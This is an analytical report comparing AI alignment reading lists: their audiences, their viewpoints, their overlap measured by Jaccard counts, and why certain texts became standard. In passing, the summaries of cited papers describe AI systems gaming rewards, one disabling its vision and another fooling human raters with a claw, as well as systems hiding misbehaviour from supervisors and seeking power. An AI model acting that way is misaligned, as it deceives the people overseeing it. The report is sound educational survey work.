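Vanessa Kosoy's list has very little in common with Redwood's. She works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes one goal of this work as finding a way for an AI system to reliably learn a user's values and act on them. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* consists mostly of textbooks and technical papers on computational complexity, functional analysis, probability, category theory and the theory of reinforcement learning. It has no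 headings on language models, human feedback or governance. A student could finish AGISF and have barely begun on the background that Kosoy thinks alignment requires, but if she is wrong, a student could spend years on her list before reaching the problems that matter.

Kosoy compiled her reading list because people kept asking her what to study, and she published it though she hadn't read every book from cover to cover. She later explained that it was only for people who wanted to understand or contribute to her agenda, not a general introduction, and that she still used it with her MATS scholars.

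A researcher who already knows the field can have trouble with Vanessa Kosoy's approach. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes attributed this partly to how she explained it and partly to differences between her underlying assumptions and his own. A simpler text on the same theory could help with the explanation, and Byrnes tried to write one for readers with minimal mathematics. It would not settle the differences in assumptions, because a reader could understand Kosoy perfectly and still disagree about what an alignment researcher should work on.

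Reading lists can also differ in both audience and theory, as with the curriculum for "Key Phenomena in AI Risk", a seven-week reading group in summer 2023. *Announcing Key Phenomena in AI Risk* (2023) invited people from fields such as philosophy, biology and the cognitive and social sciences who were interested in conceptual research. TJ, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the curriculum with others and tried to keep it largely neutral about how to solve alignment. It covers what could go wrong when systems pursue goals effectively, particularly when people fail to direct those goals well.

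Participants in Key Phenomena spent nearly all their time on the problem, compared with about half in Ngo's 2022 edition. They discussed instrumental convergence, which Ngo also taught, but spent another week on systems that try to predict everything, and one on the ways that many separate optimising systems could push the world in a harmful direction without working together. The organisers ran it again that winter, according to *Announcing new round of Key Phenomena in AI Risk* (2023). They were neutral only about solutions, since building a list around misdirected optimisation means assuming something about where the danger comes from, and someone mainly worried about misuse, for instance, would have started elsewhere.

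### Testing texts on machine-learning researchers

Most of the case so far rests on what curators believe about their readers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, December 2022) reports a small pilot study in which researchers rated texts themselves. Gates and Burns randomly selected researchers who had published at one of three major machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2021 and sent them all the same materials. About 28 researchers rated each text. Gates and Burns mainly looked for short pieces written for machine-learning researchers, but included some other kinds for comparison.

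The participants rated eight talks and texts, and also saw three pages of forecasts that they didn't rate. They scored each talk or text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. Gates and Burns grouped items with similar scores, so the table gives ranges where several items shared a place. They did not rank Christiano's talk for agreement.

| Material, in overall order | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
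|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (introduction and three posts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
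| Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6–7 | not placed | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field. In written comments, several asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fears, and they wanted the arguments to be "realistic" instead of "speculative". Gates and Burns thought the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were great, and noted that all three were popular among effective altruists. They concluded that texts effective altruists like may not work well for machine-learning researchers, and that the field needed more short technical introductions.

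MATS, by contrast, assigns Christiano's talk under two separate questions in its strategy curriculum because the talk has so much important content. The same talk can evidently be very useful to a scholar choosing a research direction and do little for a conference author who has not yet decided that alignment matters. But the study also gives some support for a common list, because a general curriculum can contain a text that specialists like. The most popular item in the study, Steinhardt's series, has the same theme as the piece by him that Ngo assigned in week 1 of his 2022 edition.

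With about 28 readers, the exact order means little. Steinhardt's series had an average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4. Someone who read the study calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time. This is only a rough check, because it treated the scores as coming from separate groups when the same people rated both. Gates considered a fuller analysis but could not work out how to do one. The difference between the top and the bottom is more believable, since Steinhardt came first and Carlsmith last or joint last on every question.

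The order of reading is another problem. Everyone began with Russell and Bowman, then moved on to Steinhardt, followed by Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano, whose three pieces they liked least. A participant annoyed by Carlsmith's talk might well have been less patient with the next two. Participants could also see who had written each piece, so some of the preference for technical authors may have been a preference for familiar names.

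Gates and Burns tested only one kind of reader. To show that different readers need different texts, they would have had to find that another group, such as philosophy students, ranked the same eight items differently. It is plausible that the lower-ranked pieces are popular among effective altruists, but Gates and Burns called the evidence for this anecdotal.

The items also differed in what they claimed. One commenter pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, while some of the popular pieces were much milder. People may simply have preferred milder claims. The commenter suggested measuring how much each text changed its readers' views, which the three questions did not do.

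Field later designed a test that did measure this. In Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly chosen texts. One was the Russell essay from the pilot study, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Since each person read only one text, an earlier text could not affect reactions to a later one. But with 111 people divided among four texts, each text had at most about 28 readers, again too few to detect anything but a large difference.

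Field's survey is more useful for showing what the experts already knew. All had some familiarity with machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. The least concerned also tended to be the least familiar with AI safety. A list for these readers could skip Ngo's optional week on machine learning, but would have to explain carefully why an AI system might have goals. The philosophy students at Queens College needed both that explanation and the introduction to machine learning. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, so the percentages may not hold for machine-learning researchers in general, but such large gaps in knowledge are a good reason to adapt the first few readings.

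The general public seems even harder to assess. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes a poll of about 570 Americans by the research group AI Impacts. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, before and after reading one short argument. In the main poll, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. One of the eleven arguments was a control, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the others, but respondents rated it the third most compelling.

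The poll suggests that readers' opinions of a text are a poor guide to how much they got from it, though AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and results for a paragraph may not hold for a whole reading list. A curator who picks the most popular readings for each audience could end up with several well-liked lists that don't teach people much.

### Whether newcomers can tell which list suits them

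Even if different readers need different lists, a newcomer may not know which one to choose. Defenders of many lists can reply that each should be clearly labeled, so that people can choose by background and by the view they want to explore. Five of the six lists in this section name the readers they suit, and the sixth, Redwood's, at least names the fellows it was for. Only three of the six are clear about the theory behind them (own count, from what the compilers wrote in the lists or their announcements).

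| List | Intended readers | Stated viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Queens College philosophy course | Students with no background in AI | None on alignment, only the disciplines it combines |
| CS 2881 | Students with mathematics, programming and machine learning | A focus on measurement and scale, and Barak's job at OpenAI |
| MATS strategy curriculum | Scholars who have taken the AISF alignment course | None, though Fernandez later commented on trying to be impartial |
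| Redwood's list | Redwood's own fellows, with no prerequisites given | Opinionated, with a focus on Redwood's topics |
| Kosoy's list | People who want to work on her agenda | In the title |
| Key Phenomena | Philosophers and scientists interested in conceptual research | Risk from misdirected optimisation, neutral about solutions |

Some of this information is missing where newcomers find the lists. Four of the six lists have entries on AISafety.com's *Self-study* page. The entry for Key Phenomena mentions its neutrality about solutions but not the philosophers and biologists it was meant for. The MATS entry does not mention that scholars should already have taken an introductory course. Of the 24 descriptions on the page, six name a type of reader or a level of study, such as economists or PhD students, and four indicate a viewpoint (own count, leaving out descriptions that name only a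 goal, such as moving into technical work). The page's categories go by subject, so a philosophy student and a software engineer who both choose "technical alignment" will see the same fifteen entries.

Labels can also be wrong. Barak's syllabus required proofs and information theory, but one student wrote in Harvard's evaluation that the course "doesn't use any real math", and 31% of respondents found it easy or very easy. A capable student without much mathematics might have read the prerequisites and never applied. Curators could prevent some of this by asking people who had finished a list what they had needed to know.

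Labels for viewpoints are harder to use than labels for audiences. Newcomers know whether they can program or have studied philosophy, but not whether they favour the learning-theoretic agenda, and "agnostic of solution paradigms" means little to someone who has never seen a solution. This is a serious weakness in the case for dividing first lists by theory, although people who have read one introduction could use such labels to choose what to read next. Plainer wording would also help beginners. The description of Kosoy's list, which calls it "math-heavy", could add that it is for people who think alignment will need a mathematical theory of agents first.

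## How much the lists overlap

If the fifty lists mostly assigned the same texts, it would hardly matter which one a newcomer picked, and the field would in effect already have a common starting list. With little overlap, two people could each finish an introduction to alignment without reading any of the same texts.

No published study seems to have measured how much these lists overlap. The nearest research is on related subjects. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) found that 75 of 3,395 computing syllabuses had substantive content on AI ethics, but that count doesn't show whether the courses use the same readings. The overlap figures below are all this report's own counts from the lists.

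### How to count shared texts

The count covers only core readings, meaning those that a list marks as core, required or recommended. It leaves out optional weeks and optional introductions to machine learning.

A chapter, an extract, a repost, and a company's blog post about its own paper all count as the same work as the original. This can overstate the overlap, because two lists may include different parts of the same book. Each post in a blog series counts as a separate work, as do summaries by other people.

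Jaccard overlap and containment are both useful measures. Jaccard overlap is the number of works on both lists divided by the number of distinct works on either. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. Containment is the share of one list's works that also appear on the other. Jaccard overlap is always low when one list is much longer than the other. A list of six texts copied from a list of 49 would have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.12 with the original, even though the short list's containment would be 1.

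For example, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* lists four core readings for the first week of the AGISF course that began in January 2022. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which was adapted from AGISF, includes three of them.

| Week 1 reading | AGISF, January 2022 | Adapted list |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, *Four background claims* | Yes | No |
| Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles* | Yes | Yes |
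| Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* | Yes | Yes |
| Karnofsky, on forecasting AI with "biological anchors" | Yes | No |
| Christiano, *Three impacts of machine intelligence* | No | Yes |

The lists share two of five distinct works, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Containment is 2/3, or 0.67, for the shorter list and 2/4, or 0.5, for the longer one. The shared readings are not quite identical, because the adapted list assigns a smaller part of Ngo's report.

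The result also depends on the edition. Later in 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* had a fifth core reading in week 1, by Steinhardt. Using that edition lowers the Jaccard overlap to 0.33, while the containment of the shorter list stays at 0.67.

### Why even an adapted list differs

The list adapted from AGISF shares little with it, probably partly because its compilers worked from an earlier edition. The adapted list still requires *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, which Ngo had made optional by the end of 2021. Over the whole course, ten of the adapted list's 20 required works are core readings in the January 2022 edition, compared with eight in the later one.

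Many of the remaining differences are about which texts to require. Another six of the 20 works appear in Ngo's later edition as further readings rather than required ones. Counting them raises the containment of the adapted list from 0.40 to 0.70. Comparing only the core readings could therefore overstate how much new material the compilers added.

People who adapt a list also add to it. BASIS, a student group, adapted its policy syllabus from the one used by AISST, Harvard's student group. Both syllabuses start week 1 with the same 12.5 minutes of a video on neural networks, but BASIS added an introductory meeting before week 1, with two texts from 2025.

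### The ten lists

Seven of the lists in the comparison are their compilers' own selections. They are the later 2022 edition of AGISF, the philosophy course at Queens College, the MATS strategy curriculum, 80,000 Hours' eleven readings, Redwood's list, AISafety.info's page of introductions, and *Research Papers* from Princeton AI Alignment, a student group. The AISafety.info page has well over a hundred entries but puts six of them under "top recommendations". *Research Papers* lists six papers for a foundation and four on technical work.

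The other three are derived lists. They are the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, the syllabus of CUEA, an effective altruism group at Columbia University, and the *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), which doesn't name the group that runs it. The last two don't state that they are adaptations, but the wording makes it fairly clear. CUEA's syllabus introduces its second week with a sentence from Ngo's document and refers participants to AGISF's page for their projects. The *Spring 2025* document refers readers to a "Learn More section" at the end, which it lacks but Ngo's document has.

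| List | Readings in the count | Distinct works |
|---|---|---|
| AGISF, later 2022 edition | Core, weeks 1–7 | 36 |
| Philosophy course | Required | 30 |
| MATS | Not marked optional, weeks 1–6 | 36 |
| AISafety.info | Top recommendations | 6 |
| Princeton | All | 10 |
| 80,000 Hours | All | 11 |
| Redwood | Recommended, core weeks 1–4 | 49 |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* (derived) | Required | 20 |
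| CUEA (derived) | Required, weeks 1–4 | 24 |
| *Spring 2025* (derived) | Core, weeks 1–8 | 34 |

The AGISF total includes all three week 7 posts, although participants choose one. The MATS total leaves out the seventh week because attendance was "highly optional". The Redwood total leaves out alternatives and counterarguments listed beneath a recommended reading.

Three other candidate lists are not in the panel because a full set of core titles was not available for any of them. They are the Brown AI Safety Team's list for autumn 2024, the list from TAISI in Toronto for autumn 2025, and the list for the introductory track of AI Safety USC at the University of Southern California. The Toronto list would have been a derived list anyway.

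### How much any two lists share

The table gives the number of works that each pair of the seven independent lists has in common, with the Jaccard overlap in brackets.

| | Philosophy | MATS | AISafety.info | Princeton | 80,000 Hours | Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGISF** | 1 (0.02) | 3 (0.04) | 1 (0.02) | 2 (0.05) | 0 | 1 (0.01) |
| **Philosophy** | | 1 (0.02) | 0 | 2 (0.05) | 0 | 0 |
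| **MATS** | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0.04) |
| **AISafety.info** | | | | 1 (0.07) | 0 | 0 |
| **Princeton** | | | | | 0 | 0 |
| **80,000 Hours** | | | | | | 2 (0.03) |

The lists overlap very little. Eleven of the 21 pairs have no core reading in common, and the average Jaccard overlap is 0.016. The highest, 0.07, is between AISafety.info's and Princeton's short lists, which share one paper. Containment is never higher than 0.20, so no list includes more than a fifth of another.

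If the seven compilers had each picked texts at random from the same pool, the expected number of works that two lists share would be the product of their lengths divided by the size of the pool. The table has 17 matches in total, which is what we would expect from a pool of about 750 texts. The alignment literature is surely larger than that, so the compilers probably agree more often than chance would predict, but the overlap is still so small that a newcomer moving from one list to another would hardly notice it.

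Some of the disagreement between the lists arises only because they were compiled at different times. AGISF and 80,000 Hours have no entries in common, but nine of 80,000 Hours' eleven readings came out in June 2024 or later, so Ngo could not have assigned them in 2022. The other two are Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI and Karnofsky's series *The Most Important Century*. Ngo included both in some form, with an earlier version of the paper as further reading and one post from the series as a core reading.

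A list's purpose also affects how much it overlaps with others. The MATS list builds on the AISF alignment course, so MATS had good reason to avoid repeating that course's readings. Even so, it shares three works with AGISF, more than one might expect. One is Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* acknowledges that many scholars will know it but suggests they read it again.

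Counting only core readings also lowers the figures. Redwood Research recommends two of 80,000 Hours' eleven core readings, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, but lists at least seven when its optional and extended readings are included. Only one of Princeton AI Alignment's ten papers is a top recommendation on AISafety.info, but five are somewhere on the page. All five are from Princeton's foundation group, and none of its four technical papers are on the page.

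These compilers therefore know many of the same texts but put different ones first. The overlap is little help to a beginner, who will probably read only the core. It does make a common core seem more achievable, because the compilers would mostly have to agree on which texts to prioritize.

The derived lists are much closer to AGISF.

| Derived list | Works shared with AGISF | Jaccard overlap | Containment of the derived list |
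|---|---|---|---|
| CUEA | 10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | 8 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| *Spring 2025* | 7 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Across the six pairs of AGISF and these three lists, the average Jaccard overlap is 0.12, about seven times the average for the independent lists. Still, most of the required works are different. A student who took AGISF and one who took the Columbia course would have ten works in common out of 50.

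Groups share optional readings too. The *Spring 2025* curriculum lists four further readings for its week on the current trajectory of AI, and all four are among the seven in *Week 1* of the 2026 curriculum from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). They include an explanation of the biological anchors forecast and a paper on how to balance model size against training data. Two groups are unlikely to have chosen the same four independently, so one probably copied the other or both copied a third.

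### How often each text recurs

Pairwise figures can hide a small set of texts that many lists share, so the next table shows how many lists include each work, first for the seven independent lists and then for all ten.

| Number of lists a work is on | Works, independent lists only | Works, all ten lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 169 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
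| Total distinct works | 163 | 204 |

Of the 163 works on the seven independent lists, 92% are on just one, and none is on more than three. Adding the derived lists raises the number of works on more than one list from 13 to 35, largely because the derived lists repeat AGISF's choices.

The effect is clearest for the most common texts. These are the 13 works that at least three of the ten lists assign.

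| Work | All ten lists | Without derived lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 5 | 3 |
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | 4 | 3 |
| Irving and colleagues, *AI safety via debate* | 4 | 1 |
| Christiano, *AI alignment landscape* | 3 | 2 |
| Soares, *Four background claims* | 3 | 2 |
| Ngo and colleagues, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* | 3 | 2 |
| Dafoe, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* | 3 | 2 |
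| Redwood's paper *AI Control* | 3 | 2 |
| Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles* | 3 | 1 |
| Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 3 | 1 |
| Christiano and colleagues, *Deep RL from human preferences* | 3 | 1 |
| Krakovna and colleagues, *Specification gaming* | 3 | 1 |
| Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In* | 3 | 1 |

Only AGISF assigns *AI safety via debate* once the derived lists are removed, although the full count makes it look like one of the three most widely assigned texts in the field. The paper may well deserve its place, but three of its four appearances could come from one decision by Ngo. The right-hand column is a better guide to which texts curators independently value, though its differences are too small to rank most of the works.

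Six more works appear on two of the independent lists and on none of the derived lists: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, Carlsmith's report on scheming, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*.

Which works rank highest in the table also depends on what counts as the same work. Bostrom's book is on three independent lists, but each assigns different parts of it. MATS assigns chapter 6, and AGISF assigns chapter 7. The philosophy course assigns the first pages and the chapter on paths to superintelligence, along with a paper that has the same title and argument as chapter 7. If each chapter counted as a separate work, the philosophy course and MATS would have no readings in common, and *What failure looks like* would be the only text on three lists.

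AGISF and MATS assign different posts from Karnofsky's series *The Most Important Century*, and 80,000 Hours recommends the whole series. If any post counted as the whole series, the series would be on three independent lists, as many as Bostrom and Christiano. Overlap is low whichever rule is used. Under the stricter rule for books, 12 of the 21 pairs of lists share nothing, and under the looser rule for series, nine share nothing.

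Lists can also share an author without sharing a text. Carlsmith's work is a core reading on four of the seven independent lists. MATS and Redwood use his report on scheming, 80,000 Hours uses his paper on power-seeking, and the philosophy course uses his essay on how future people might look back on the present. AGISF and the philosophy course both include governance readings by Allan Dafoe, but one assigns his account of how the field could have an impact and the other assigns his research agenda. People who used different lists would probably recognise many of the same names, even if they couldn't discuss a particular argument in detail.

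### Whether the lists cover the same topics

Two courses can teach the same idea from different texts, so low overlap in readings doesn't mean that newcomers learn different things. The table lists the topics in the week headings of MIT AI Alignment's spring 2026 curriculum and shows which of them also have a heading, or a listed question within a week, on four of the independent lists.

| MIT topic | AGISF | Philosophy | MATS | Redwood |
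|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to machine learning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Current trajectory of AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Outer alignment | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Inner alignment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threat models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control and scalable oversight | Oversight only | No | Control only | Control only |
| Interpretability and evaluations | Interpretability only | No | No | No |
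| Governance and liability | Governance only | Governance only | Yes | Governance only |
| Research and careers | Yes | No | Partly | No |

AGISF covers all nine topics at least in part, although Ngo wrote it more than three years earlier. Agent foundations is the only one of his main subjects that doesn't fit under MIT's headings. MATS covers seven topics, and the philosophy course and Redwood cover five each. All four lists cover the trajectory of AI, how it could cause a catastrophe, and governance, but no text appears on all four.

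So the choice of list affects which texts newcomers read much more than which topics they learn about. This weakens the argument that people need a common list to understand one another, because they can learn what a threat model is from Bostrom, Christiano or Redwood's researchers. But if a group wants to discuss whether a particular scenario is realistic, its members still need to have read the same one.

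Broad headings can also make lists seem more alike than they are. MIT puts control and scalable oversight in the same week, so AGISF and Redwood both match it. But AGISF teaches only scalable oversight, the subject of Ngo's fifth week, and Redwood teaches only control. If these were counted as two topics, AGISF and Redwood would not match on either.

Two lists can also use the same reading for different purposes. AGISF and Redwood use *What failure looks like* to show how misaligned AI could cause a disaster. MATS lists it in the governance week, under a question about catastrophes that could happen only in a world with several powerful AI systems.

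Even the order of topics in a student group's curriculum can show where the curriculum came from. BlueDot's *Template Session Plans* (2024) go from human feedback to scalable oversight and then to interpretability. TAISI's copy keeps this order but adds a week on robustness, unlearning and control before interpretability. Like TAISI's copy, a student programme called *AI, AGI, AI Safety* goes from human feedback through scalable oversight, robustness and unlearning to interpretability, and then to technical governance.

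### How far the figures apply

The seven independent lists are a small, non-random sample of the fifty or more that exist. Several were included because they differ from AGISF in purpose or audience, which makes low overlap more likely. The lists date from 2022 to 2026 and contain from six to 49 works. Seven general introductions from the same year would probably overlap more.

The average doesn't depend much on any one list, however. Leaving out each of the seven in turn gives averages between 0.012 and 0.021. Removing Princeton's list, whose ten papers include several that other lists also assign, gives the lowest average, and removing the 80,000 Hours list gives the highest.

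Nobody has checked these counts independently. Another person might count Redwood's nested readings differently, or decide that a blog post about a paper is not the same work as the paper. Such choices would change individual cells by one or two works, which is a lot when the highest count in any cell is three. The ranking of pairs is therefore unreliable, but making the lists look similar would take far more than a few corrections.

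The panel probably also has too few derived lists to represent what newcomers use. Student groups often copy a curriculum, and all three candidates without full titles were student lists. Members of different university reading groups may share much more reading than the average of 0.016 suggests, though this may not be true of people who pick a list from a directory.

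## Which texts became standard, and why

No text was on more than three of the seven independent lists, so most newcomers will miss any given alignment text, even a "standard" one. The seven usual candidates for a standard text (the last is a pair of posts) serve different purposes on a list and seem to have become popular for different reasons.

### What the texts argue

MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) is probably the quickest introduction to the argument about AI risk. Nate Soares wrote it to explain why his institute's work matters. He claims that humans have a general ability to solve problems, that AI systems could have far more of it, that the decisions of such systems would shape the future, and that the results won't be good by default. He answers at least one objection to each claim. For example, he disputes the view that general intelligence is too complicated to program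 for centuries by arguing that the human genus split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which left evolution little time to add anything very complex. He is least sure of the third claim, because it depends on whether an AI system could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage.

The post works well as a checklist. A student who rejects the conclusion has to say which claim is wrong, and the group can then discuss it. Some of the reasoning is dated, though. Soares writes that computers do exactly what people program them to do, and imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people for experiments. Developers of current language models train the model and then try to find out what it has learned, rather than writing down a goal like this.

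Soares supports his fourth claim by referring readers to a philosophy paper, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and a machine could likewise be excellent at pursuing a pointless goal.

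The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the AGISF students met in Bostrom's book. In the paper, he argues that an agent has reason to protect its goals as well as itself, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent changing its own goals to convince a trading partner that it will keep a promise.

Lists need Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", or the matching chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, because many beginners assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that it shouldn't hurt people. "The Superintelligent Will" covers which minds are possible but not which goals a real training process would produce, so lists also need a text on that part of the argument.

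Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately avoided superintelligence, because they thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They wrote about accidents with ordinary machine-learning systems, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
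| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out mopping strategies and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows why the paper appeals to people who want to run experiments. Penalising a robot for any difference between a room's present and initial states would also give it a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better idea is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is unsafe for a robot carrying a heavy box. A third option is to penalise "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's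 possible actions can carry into its future state. This measure can miss the scale of an action's effects. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still explained AI safety using the problems and the cleaning robot example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It also mentioned a newer survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that also covers monitoring and effects on wider systems.

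*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) does not mention alignment. In two printed pages, it reviews the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, this time with learning through self-play as well as search. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

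Ngo's curriculum links the essay to alignment by using it to help show that people could build a capable system without understanding it. This doesn't fit well with Soares's picture of a programmer who writes the goal down. A facilitator could ask students which picture better describes the systems they use.

By 2020, Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments about risk because the early work was often hard to apply to modern machine learning and the later work was scattered and brief. He had planned only to summarise other people's views, but *AGI safety from first principles* grew to about 15,000 words and became a statement of his own views. He argues that humans control the Earth because of their intelligence, so if they build something more intelligent that doesn't want to obey them, they could end up as the second most powerful "species". His four premises are that people will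 build superintelligent AI, that it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that the agents will therefore gain control of the future.

Since all four premises have to hold, the probability of the whole argument is a product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

A reader who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance should give the conclusion only about 41% (this report's calculation). At the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives no numbers but ranks the premises from most to least confident as first, fourth, third and second. He admits that he may have relied too much on comparisons with humans. He also warns against saying that AI safety would still be a top priority if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%, because he thinks the field's basic concepts would probably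 be confused if the chance were that low.

This report is the core of the AGISF view of the problem, but Ngo soon found fault with it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite it as an example of writing that dealt with deep learning "very informally". They rebuild the argument around a large model that first learns from a great deal of data and is then fine-tuned with human feedback. They expect three problems: the model could learn to misbehave only where its supervisors won't notice, acquire goals that persist in situations unlike its training, and seek power to achieve those goals.

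Ngo and colleagues support each step of their argument with experiments where they can. In one, people gave feedback to a system learning to grab a ball with a claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked to them like grabbing. In another, agents learned to open boxes in a game where keys were scarce, and kept collecting keys even when there were far more keys than boxes. The second kind of failure can get worse as a system improves, because a planner with flawed goals will reach the wrong outcome more reliably if its model of the world is more accurate. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own design and training, which Ngo and colleagues take as an early sign that models could learn to reason about how people supervise them.

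These examples are small for such a large conclusion. The authors know this, and argue that people have to reason about severe risks before anyone can observe them cleanly. This is probably the best of the seven for a reader who finds Bostrom too abstract and the cleaning robot example too mild.

The last candidate is an exchange between Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It serves to show newcomers that leading researchers disagree. The Turing Prize's *Recommended Resources*, an undated list for people who want to learn about alignment, includes both posts in its advanced section, under a question about what leaders in the field believe. But both men think AI could end in disaster, so the pair shows newcomers only part of the range of opinion.

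### Why these texts recur

The table shows where two general lists put the seven candidates. The reading times are the curators' own estimates.

| Text | AISafety.info | Turing Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *Four Background Claims* | Top recommendation, 10 min | Introductory, 10 min |
| *The Superintelligent Will* | Not listed | Not listed |
| *Concrete Problems* | Longer introductions | Not listed |
| *The Bitter Lesson* | Not listed | Not listed |
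| *AGI safety from first principles* | Longer introductions | Introductory, 2 hours |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Short introductions | Not listed |
| *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply | Short introductions, as one entry | Advanced, 45 and 30 min |

Quality must explain some of their popularity, but hardly anyone has compared these texts with the alternatives. None of the seven was among the eight items that Gates and Burns showed to machine-learning researchers. The best direct evidence is the comments under *AGI safety from first principles*. One reader called it a new favourite for laying out the full argument and expected to send it to new people quite a lot. But people who finish a 15,000-word report and comment on it are likely to be those who enjoyed it.

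Curators sometimes choose texts for their influence rather than their quality. 80,000 Hours picked its eleven readings because they contain the most influential ideas in the current debate, and it doesn't agree with everything in them. This can become circular, since being on reading lists is one way for a text to gain influence.

Brevity clearly helps the texts by Soares and Sutton. The six top recommendations on AISafety.info are ordered from shortest to longest, so Soares's post probably comes first because it takes ten minutes to read, and its position is little evidence of whether the curators think it is the best. But the list also includes a survey that takes about six hours, and two of the standard texts are long too. A curator who likes a long text can assign part of it, as Ngo did with his own report.

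The evidence of copying between lists is strongest for Ngo's report and *The Bitter Lesson*. Of the seven independent lists, only AGISF had either as a core reading, and the list adapted from it then included both. Ngo compiled the AGISF curriculum and wrote or co-wrote two of the seven standard texts, so some of the apparent agreement in the field is one person's opinion of what beginners should read. He may well have been right. The course also helped some texts reach more people in other ways. For example, TYPE III AUDIO recorded Soares's post for AI Safety Fundamentals.

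Copying cannot explain why *Concrete Problems* became standard, since two compilers chose it independently and none of the derived lists requires it. Other overlaps may also have arisen without copying. The Turing Prize's list opens with Soares's post and Ngo's report, both week 1 readings in AGISF in January 2022. Its compilers may have chosen them because they started from MIRI's view of the problem, as six of the list's ten introductory and advanced readings are by people from MIRI or are on MIRI's website (own count).

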